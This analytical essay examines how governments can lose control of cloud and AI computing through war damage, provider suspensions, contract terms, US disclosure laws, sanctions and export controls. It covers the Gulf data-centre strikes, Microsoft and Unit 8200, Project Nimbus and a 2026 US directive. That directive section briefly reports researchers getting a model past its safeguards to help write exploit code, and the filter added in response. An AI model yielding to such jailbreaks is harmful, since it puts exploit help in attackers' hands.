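On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. A strike near a third site, in Bahrain, also damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned recovery would take a long time because of the physical damage.

AWS advised its customers to restore their systems from backups in other Regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. That advice suited an online shop, but a ministry legally required to keep medical records in the country would have had to break the law or wait for repairs. If it had obeyed the law strictly beforehand, it would have had no foreign backup to restore.

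Some customers who waited lost their data. AWS divides each Region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep running if one fails. In September AWS said that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE's three zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain Region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. By then, most customers had resumed work in other Regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

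Separate zones work well against a fire or a power failure, which usually affects one site. They are less reliable in a war, when an enemy can hit several sites in a night, a weakness that CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* also identifies. A ministry's choices look roughly like this:

| Where the records are | Loss of one building | Attack on several sites in the country | Who could interfere with the copies |
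|---|---|---|---|
| One zone at home | Probably lost | Probably lost | The provider and, through it, Washington |
| Three zones at home | Safe | Possibly lost | The provider and, through it, Washington |
| At home, with an encrypted copy in the provider's foreign Region | Safe | Safe | The provider, Washington and the host country, though none can read the copy if the ministry keeps the keys at home |
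| At home, with an encrypted copy at a foreign company's site abroad | Safe | Safe | The host country and the second company; the American provider can't delete this copy |

For most records, the third or fourth arrangement seems clearly better than strict residency. The ministry keeps control over who can read the data and accepts that a foreign court or company might block one copy of it. It also needs to keep a copy of the keys somewhere safe, since an encrypted backup is useless if the only key was destroyed along with the original data. Military and intelligence files are harder, because an enemy may keep a stolen copy for years, hoping to break the encryption later.

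If the health ministry lost its 1,000 chips, it would still need chips to process its copy of the records, and it would be looking for them abroad at the same time as every other customer in the Region. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI capacity already is. A sensible ministry would reserve perhaps 100 chips in another country, enough to keep answering doctors' most urgent questions while it waits for replacements.

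The strikes also both strengthen and weaken the case for American operation. Amazon's customers could recover because the company had Regions on other continents, which a purely Emirati operator might not have had. But Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran also said it targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres helped its enemies' military and intelligence work. A hospital system could therefore go down because of other customers' work, or because Amazon runs the site. An Emirati operator might have attracted less attention, though Iran was attacking Gulf states that hosted American forces anyway.

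The UAE has responded by trying to protect data centres at home. Six people told Reuters that the government was revising its plan for the five-gigawatt campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Iran had released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it beside an air base that American forces use. The government is considering smaller sites across the country instead of one ten-square-mile site, with air defences, some sites underground, and the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

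Dispersed sites are also poorly suited to training one very large model, and they give an operator more places to guard and American officials more places to inspect. Building a data centre inside a mountain would not protect it from a command sent from the control plane. To keep a military data centre running in a crisis, the UAE would also need its own management software inside the mountain and staff who could run it without Microsoft's help.

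## Two Israeli contracts: one provider could stop service, two reportedly could not

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence, which had reportedly stored millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The UAE's military would need its own management software to survive this kind of interruption. Google and Amazon also supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. Leaked documents suggest that both companies promised not to cut the government off even if it broke their rules.

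The Israeli state is the customer in both cases, and all three providers are American, so much of the difference in control comes from the contracts.

### How Microsoft found out

The unit was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The article comes from a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Before using Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and its staff described the aim as "a million calls an hour".

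Microsoft told the journalists that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It warned that it couldn't see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. But the archive the journalists described was on Azure, so neither limit explains why Microsoft missed it.

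The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The review went on until June 2026, when Microsoft announced that it was complete (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Covington's factual findings had not changed since September.

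### What the business records could show

Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's content, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's account.

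Such records are much more useful for supporting an accusation than for prompting one. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025. +972 Magazine equates this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but adds that some of the data may have belonged to other army units. Someone who saw only the storage bill would know that the ministry was a very large customer, but not whether it was storing audio, drone video or ordinary backups. Once the journalists' sources had described the archive and its location, investigators knew which records to look for.

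In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The obstacle he described was a promise to customers. Confidential computing would have added a technical obstacle, but Microsoft could still have used the same bills and emails in its investigation.

A provider can learn more from records of AI services than from records of storage. If a customer rents bare chips, the provider has a record of chip-hours, but a customer that buys a ready-made translation service will normally have "translation" on its bill. The provider can therefore learn something about the type of work without measuring how power use varies over time. Microsoft has said that it sells the ministry AI services, including language translation, but it has not said which services its investigators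 found in the records. Heavy use of translation by an intelligence unit with an enormous storage account would at least have been a reason to ask about the work.

Microsoft could also act on the records without reading the customer's content. It disabled particular subscriptions, which is more precise than closing a customer's whole account. Heim and colleagues rated closing a whole account as highly feasible. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, as did many other agreements, including licences for Office and Windows.

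The suspension probably came too late to affect the archive. According to the Guardian's September report, excerpted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, while Microsoft took seven weeks to act. If Microsoft had frozen the account on the first day, it might have kept the data in place, but it would have cut off a military customer in wartime based on a newspaper report.

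The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) criticises the inquiry for never examining the data, so Microsoft can't say what the unit stored or how the army used it. Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, a claim that storage records can't confirm or refute.

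Microsoft says customer privacy required this approach. That is reasonable up to a point, since a provider that opened one government's files after a press report would give every other government a reason to leave. But the approach leaves the public with a vague finding. Microsoft has said the evidence supports "elements" of the reporting, without identifying the elements it couldn't support.

Microsoft partly got around this problem by giving the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. The ministry can read its own files, so it could presumably have shown some of them to an expert both sides accepted. Microsoft hasn't reported any answer that led it to restore the services. It also hasn't said whether the ministry had this chance before the cut-off or only afterwards, a difference that would matter a great deal to a customer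 such as a hospital.

Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the suspension an "important first step". The organisation and five partners urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end any relationship that contributed to abuses. Microsoft had disabled services to only one of the dozens of Israeli army units that had bought its cloud services.

### Whether Microsoft's staff could have caught it earlier

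Microsoft may have known about the archive before journalists reported on it, because some of its employees apparently had a good idea of what Unit 8200 was doing. Its engineers worked with the unit daily, and some had served in it. Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes The Guardian's finding that, according to the leaked documents, engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. The unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material.

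One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to know exactly what the data was. But they knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Because the unit was an eavesdropping agency that needed almost unlimited storage, they could probably have inferred that the files were intercepted conversations.

Microsoft's headquarters investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about the ministry's activities, according to The Decoder. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in 2026 because of the inquiry, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026), and several other managers reportedly left too. Microsoft did not mention these departures in its final summary.

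The summary does announce five changes:

- a stricter review before Microsoft signs contracts related to national security
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
- periodic checks on how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use and on when to raise a concern
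- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

Microsoft's changes are mostly an attempt to get better information from its own staff, which suggests that it sees the failure as at least partly internal. None of them involves reading customers' content or installing new technical monitoring.

The review before signing is probably the weakest of these because it depends on what the customer says it will do. Microsoft says Unit 8200 wanted to test Azure's security, and a reviewer in 2021 might well have approved that. Periodic checks would have had a better chance of detecting the archive, since it took years to build up. They would also have run against Microsoft's commercial interest, since its internal documents from 2023 forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from the unit over five years.

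An employee with a security clearance from the customer's government may learn what a project is for but be legally forbidden to tell headquarters. Microsoft has promised to keep obeying clearance laws everywhere it works. An anonymous reporting channel doesn't make such disclosures lawful, so the employees who know most about a project may be less able than others to use it.

Microsoft had supervised some Israeli work more closely. For several weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the government emergency help in finding hostages, outside the normal commercial terms. It approved some requests and refused others. A provider that reviews requests individually can ask what each one is for before it helps. But few militaries would accept buying computing that way routinely, and no provider could review every job on a large cloud.

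### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in a legal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Storing data in Europe also carried other legal risks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, to the Irish data protection regulator. The group alleges that processing Palestinians' data on Azure facilitated war crimes.

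Nimbus seems designed to avoid such risks. The contract is worth $1.2 billion, runs for an initial seven years, and gives the Israeli government and military access to Google's and Amazon's cloud and AI services. Both companies built data centres in Israel for it. Microsoft also bid but lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal*.

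Those terms became public in October 2025, when The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry. According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access or restrict its use of their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. Suspending or restricting service would bring a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties.

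According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These restrictions don't include a ban on mass surveillance, which Microsoft's terms forbid. In a memo written some months after the signing, an official noted with satisfaction that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's.

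The other unusual clause concerns secret demands for data. A foreign court or police force that obtains a customer's records from a cloud company may forbid the company to tell the customer. Under the reported clause, the company would then signal the disclosure by paying Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the country concerned. The American code is +1, so the company would pay 1,000 shekels if it gave data to American authorities. Italy's code is +39, so the payment would be 3,900 shekels. If the company decided it couldn't reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000. The contract calls the payment "special compensation" and requires it within 24 hours of the disclosure.

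The code would not have distinguished the United States from Canada, since both use the dialing code +1. More seriously, former American prosecutors told The Guardian that such a payment could breach a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret, while other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law but not the spirit. The Israeli officials recorded that their demands "might collide" with American law.

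### Tender documents, the contract and the denials

Google told Engadget that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract". In an RFP, or request for proposals, a buyer tells bidders what it wants, and a government can later drop a term it asked for. But the claims about Nimbus rest on several documents, and not all of them predate the deal.

| Document | Reported content | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
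| Email from a Google lawyer, December 2020 | The winner would have to accept non-negotiable terms, and Israel could change them unilaterally | What Google expected before it won |
| A 63-page overview on the Israeli government's contracting portal | Only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the companies' cloud services | That Israel intended to replace the standard terms, but not with what |
| A document on the Nimbus marketplace for third-party software | No "permitted use" rules for services sold there | Terms for the marketplace, not necessarily for the rest of the cloud |
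| Leaked Finance Ministry papers | No suspension for breach of the companies' rules, and coded payments | The final terms, if the papers are genuine, since they reportedly include a finalised contract |

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* revealed the first three of these in December 2024. The Finance Ministry refused to give The Intercept the adjusted terms, calling them confidential. No final contract is public, so outsiders can't check the wording or look for exceptions, and the ban on suspension remains well supported but unconfirmed.

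The companies' denials leave questions about the contract open. Amazon said that it has no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". This clearly denied any working arrangement for coded payments, but it doesn't settle whether the contract contains the clause. Google called the accusations false and the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted in the final contract. Neither company answered a question about whether it had ever used the code.

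In their published replies, neither company directly denied giving up the right to suspend service. Google has long said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That could be true even if the leak is accurate, because Israel may have accepted a version of Google's rules while ensuring that Google couldn't cut it off for breaking them.

Israel's Finance Ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law. It said both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and that it would not disclose commercial terms. The ministry's response is weak evidence against the leak.

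A newer report shows how the arrangement might work in practice. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The army wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition, and reportedly used it to look for hostages as well as suspected militants.

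AWS replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. But the army had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload. If so, Amazon could tell without seeing the photographs that a military customer planned to put a large number of images through an analysis service. Even if AWS doesn't read its customers' content, it would have known enough to ask the army what it was doing.

### The two contracts compared

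The comparison below treats the leaked Nimbus terms as accurate.

| Control question | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Google, Amazon and Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the content? | The ministry. Microsoft says it did not read the content in its investigation, and attributes this to its privacy commitments | The government. Amazon says it has no visibility into workloads |
| Who can see usage data? | The ministry and Microsoft, which used storage and AI service records as evidence | The government and presumably both companies, for billing and maintenance; no public term limits what they may do with the records |
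| Who can limit or stop the service? | Microsoft, under its standard terms, and it did | The companies probably have the technical means, but the contract forbids them to stop the service over a breach of their rules |
| Whose law binds the operator? | American and Israeli law, plus European law for data in the Netherlands and Ireland | American and Israeli law; storage in Israel reduces exposure to European law but doesn't change the companies' nationality |

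From what the companies have disclosed, the arrangements look fairly similar on content and usage data. They differ mainly in who may stop the service. A government that asked its provider only about privacy and where its data is stored might not notice this difference.

Storing data in Israel also gives Nimbus a limited legal advantage. A Dutch regulator has much less reason to look into photographs stored near Tel Aviv than into an archive stored in the Netherlands. It could still take an interest in Amazon's conduct, because Amazon does business in Europe.

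### Whether a contract can hold against the provider's own government

A contract can be quite effective at stopping a provider from suspending service on its own initiative. Israeli officials worried that employees or shareholders would press the companies to drop a controversial customer. If Amazon's managers wanted to suspend service to an army unit for that reason, the certainty of a lawsuit and a large penalty would give them good reason not to. Microsoft's standard terms left it free to suspend service, whether one sees its decision as giving in to such pressure or acting on principle.

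A contract offers much less protection against a government with authority over the company. If an American court lawfully ordered Amazon to disclose data or stop a service, a private promise to a customer wouldn't normally excuse Amazon from complying. According to the leaked papers, the Israeli officials expected that the companies might have to choose between "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations".

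A contract can determine who pays if service stops. Suppose the health ministry's contract awards it $50 million if the provider suspends service for any reason. If an American order then forced a suspension, the ministry would have a claim for $50 million but couldn't use the 1,000 chips. The provider would probably argue that the order excused it from performing the contract. A court in the ministry's capital might disagree, and might be able to seize the provider's property there. That threat would give the provider a reason to challenge the order or ask for a delay, but it wouldn't by itself restore service.

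The coded payments would protect Israel even less, because the company would send the signal after handing over the data. Israel could then complain to the foreign government and move whatever data remained. Israel would be safer holding the encryption keys itself, so that the provider had only unreadable files to hand over. This works well for a stored archive but is harder for a service such as Rekognition, which has to process a readable image to recognise a face. For that, the customer would need confidential computing or its own software on machines it controlled.

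A total ban on suspension could also cause a provider to break American export rules, even if the US government had issued no order against the customer. If the Malaysian health ministry lent 800 of its chips to a Chinese company, the operator might have to cut off that company or obtain a licence. If the contract let the customer use any service for any purpose, the operator would have to break either the contract or the export rules. Lawyers on both sides would want an exception for legal requirements, and the final Nimbus contract may contain one.

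### What is lost when the provider can't enforce its rules

A provider's acceptable-use rules can protect people who have no say in the contract. Most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 reportedly stored can't vote in Israeli elections, and they couldn't negotiate with Microsoft. Publicity led Microsoft to withdraw services from the unit. The same publicity could embarrass Google or Amazon, but under the reported Nimbus terms they would break the contract if they suspended service in response.

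A provider that can't stop service also loses much of its reason to look for misuse. If an employee reports a suspicious project, the report may do little except create a record that the company knew. That record could hurt the company in court or in the press, so managers may prefer not to have it. Under a Nimbus-style contract, the provider would therefore benefit from being able to claim it had no "visibility" into the customer's work. Microsoft's new reporting channel has a purpose because the company can still act on what it learns there.

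Washington would also lose a possible check on how exported hardware is used. IFP's proposed safeguards for large export packages would have companies certify that customers use the hardware only for approved commercial purposes. A company that had promised to let a foreign army use any service it liked couldn't honestly certify that.

Israel still has a serious argument. A state is responsible for its own defence, and it is uncomfortable for a foreign company to decide which military work may continue, especially when the company hasn't read the material. Several intelligence sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks, and Microsoft could not weigh that benefit against the harm to Palestinians. A government also has little recourse if a company cuts it off by mistake. Microsoft heard the ministry's side, but it also made the decision, and the ministry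 had no outside body to appeal to.

But Israel's reported solution removes the provider's power to suspend service, even for uses that almost everyone would condemn. The customer's own law would be the only limit on use, apart from rules on copyright and resale. That may be adequate for a hospital system, where patients can usually complain to a local court or regulator, but it's a poor safeguard against a military surveilling people outside its country's electorate.

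Competition makes such rules difficult to keep. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to AWS. If it did, Microsoft enforced its rules without ending the surveillance. Globes reported that the suspension also hurt Microsoft's image in Israel. Ministries have been moving their systems to Google and Amazon, though Globes links that to the two companies' victory in the Nimbus tender. Defence officials reportedly want to renew their Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the suspension, but other providers may conclude that cutting off a military customer is bad for business.

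A government and a provider could agree to terms between those of the two contracts. The provider could suspend service only for a few serious uses named in the contract, and could suspend only the service involved. It would give its reasons and allow time for a reply, except in an emergency. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator with a suitable security clearance could examine the content without showing it to the provider. This would address the main weakness of Microsoft's inquiry, though an intelligence agency might refuse to let any outsider see its files.

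A government can also limit the damage from a suspension by putting its ministries on separate subscriptions, so that the provider can stop one ministry's system and leave the others running. If the health and interior ministries share a subscription, a suspension over police surveillance could also cut off access to hospital records.

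## What happens when Washington gives the provider an order

The American government can order a provider to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving the customer. Encryption helps a lot against an order to hand over data, but it doesn't help a ministry whose provider has to switch off the 1,000 chips the ministry uses.

### Orders to disclose data

The CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, amended the law that American investigators use to get data from cloud companies in criminal cases. It made clear that a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it keeps the data abroad. The health ministry's provider runs the machines, so a court would probably find that it has custody of the files on them. The provider would not have possession, custody, or control of a backup that the ministry left with an unrelated local company.

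To get data from a provider, American authorities need a legal order, and the provider must be able to produce the data in readable form. Belshaw therefore goes too far in *Digital colonialism is where jurisdiction matters more than geography* by concluding that the United States has "access and control" wherever the data sits. American law isn't unusual in reaching abroad. An EU regulation adopted in 2023 lets a member state's authorities demand electronic evidence from a provider regardless of where it stores the data.

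In a criminal case, investigators need a warrant to get content. A judge grants one only on probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Investigators can get account details and usage records with less, sometimes only a subpoena. Usage records, which would show which weeks an intelligence service was busy, are therefore easier to obtain than its files, and the customer's encryption doesn't cover them.

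A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that is too vague or too broad. If the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, the CLOUD Act also lets the provider object when disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable data-sharing agreement with Washington, such as Britain. For other countries, the provider can invoke comity, the principle that a court should weigh another state's laws and interests against its own, but the judge can still order disclosure.

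If only the ministry holds the keys to its stored records, investigators won't be able to read the encrypted files the provider hands over. The CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data. Without confidential computing, though, this protection ends when the server decrypts the records to process them.

Besides warrants, a foreign government has to worry about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which since 2008 has let American agencies compel American providers to help collect foreigners' communications. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. A foreign ministry is more likely to be the subject of intelligence collection than of a criminal case, so a provider's assurances about judges and probable cause may not be worth much to it.

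### What providers told French parliamentarians

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the senators asked about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, a purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public customers. Carniaux could not guarantee that such data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, according to PPC Land. ActuIA quotes the company's position: "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux was describing a legal duty, and his answer didn't show that Microsoft had ever handed over French government data.

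In May 2026 an inquiry in France's National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, questioned representatives of all three big providers under oath. Their answers, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), are hard to compare.

| Provider | Disclosures it described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | None to the American government of data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, counting secret demands | How it can publish an exact figure that includes secret demands |
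| Microsoft | None involving a European public administration; one involving a private company in three years | What the company handed over, and under which law |
| Google | FISA demands published as a range, from 0 to 500 | Whether there were none or hundreds, and whether any concerned a government |

The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that the low figures were complete. He said that if they were, the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose. That is a little unfair, since both laws cover far more than foreign governments' files. But the figures describe only the past, so they offer little reassurance to a government whose relations with Washington have worsened.

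The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed the companies on whether they would have to hand over data after losing every appeal. Microsoft and AWS replied that they would contest the demand, or that they often couldn't technically meet it. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges, whether French, American or Chilean. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's failure to answer as a yes, and the law almost certainly would require them to hand over the data.

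### The directive of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The company received an export control directive that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

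The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

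Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. This account comes from a company defending its own product. The government gave a much shorter public explanation. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

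CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A customer's billing address does not establish the citizenship of the person using the model. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

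Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the directive. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly different product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with the US government.

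Other governments' reactions to the directive are hard to separate from a wider turn against dependence on American technology. The report of the French National Assembly's inquiry, for example, calls France "vassalised" and puts public spending on software from outside Europe at about €1.5 billion a year, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. It presents the gendarmerie, which switched to open-source software in the 2000s, as a model. But the inquiry had questioned the American providers a month before the directive, and its complaints are about decades of purchasing.

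### What the directive implies for a cloud contract

The directive concerned AI models and did not require anyone to switch off rented chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is also an imperfect legal precedent for rented computing, because American export rules mostly control chips rather than cloud services. To make a provider stop serving a ministry, Washington would more naturally use sanctions, which can bar American companies from providing any service to a named person or organisation.

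The episode is more useful as evidence of how such an order might work in practice. Anthropic's foreign customers hadn't caused the problem, so a health ministry can't protect itself just by behaving well. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same day, so a ministry would have had no time to move anything and might have learned of the order only when its overnight staff noticed the effects.

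Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they wouldn't have helped a foreign ministry, because nearly all of its staff are foreign nationals. If an order with the same wording covered a provider's control-plane software, it would also shut out the provider's own local engineers. That might leave nobody legally allowed to manage the machines in the capital.

The health ministry's losses in June would have depended on which model it used. If its doctors' questions went to Fable 5, the answers would have stopped even though all 1,000 chips were working. An open-weight model on the same chips would have kept working. A ministry without an open-weight model could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, but Greenberg Traurig warns that a replacement may need its own data handling and regulatory compliance review. A hospital would also want to test the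 replacement before using it, since two models may answer the same medical question differently.

The law firm also recommends looking for indirect connections. An appointment system or coding tool may send requests to a controlled model without its users knowing, particularly if it automatically adopts the newest version. The ministry's list of AI suppliers may therefore leave out the supplier whose service fails.

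### The prosecutor's email account

Sanctions have already disrupted one international official's access to American technology. In February 2025, a few months after the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That month, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that Microsoft, a key supplier to the court, could face severe penalties for continuing to work with it. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

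Khan then lost his Microsoft email account, and reports conflict about how. The Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the address (excerpted in Nexa, 2025). Microsoft reportedly answered that the court itself had moved Khan to Proton, a Swiss email service, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*.

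On 28 May Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court (ICC) throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. In June Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the official's account and said it had consulted the court on the decision.

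In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that ending Khan's access was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record. The company still maintained that the court decided on users' access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

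Several of these statements can be true together, because Microsoft kept serving the ICC as an institution while one official lost his account. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disabled the account, and who made the decision. An American sanction led to the disconnection either way, so the answer matters less to a customer government than it might seem. If a minister lost access, the provider could still truthfully say that it never suspended the ministry's service.

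Companies seem to have some room to interpret sanctions. Microsoft had changed its policy by the time Washington sanctioned four more ICC officials, and it did not cut them off, according to The Forward. Google's representative, by contrast, told the French inquiry that a sanctioned ICC judge, Nicolas Guillou, couldn't open a personal Gmail account. A customer's access may depend partly on how cautious its provider's lawyers are. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has talked to its suppliers to discourage "overcompliance", which means cutting off more than the sanctions require.

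The court has started to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German state-owned company, though it still uses other Microsoft services. Britain's first response was calmer. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would prevent foreign suppliers from unexpectedly withdrawing software. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the government's July answer noted that Microsoft had strongly denied the reports about Khan.

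### How realistic a kill switch is

CNAS suggests that foreign fears of an American kill switch may be overblown, and the providers dismiss those fears more strongly. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the National Assembly that the probability of a kill switch being used was extremely low or even nil, because using one would be suicidal for a company with so much invested abroad. AWS cited a Dutch justice ministry study that rated the events that could interrupt its new European cloud as improbable.

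These arguments are about how likely an interruption is. A customer also needs to know whether Washington has the legal authority to order one, whether the provider can technically comply, and whether it has happened before. The answers vary with the size of the interruption, and the likelihoods below are rough judgements.

| Interruption | Legal authority | Technical ability | Precedent | Likelihood for an American ally |
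|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of an AI model | Export controls | Yes, if the company hosts the model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 | Moderate |
| Loss of a named official's account | Sanctions on the person | Yes | Khan in 2025, though who acted is disputed | Low, but higher for officials who anger Washington |
| Loss of an institution's whole service | Sanctions on the institution | Yes, if the provider runs the control plane | Washington reportedly considered it for the ICC in 2025 | Low |
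| Loss of service across a country | Country-wide sanctions | Yes, except for systems that can run alone | Russia, between 2022 and 2024 | Very low |

Washington is unlikely to suddenly switch off an ally's entire cloud, because that would damage one of America's biggest export industries and prompt other customers to look for other providers. Smaller interruptions are a more credible risk, since two have already affected people in allied countries.

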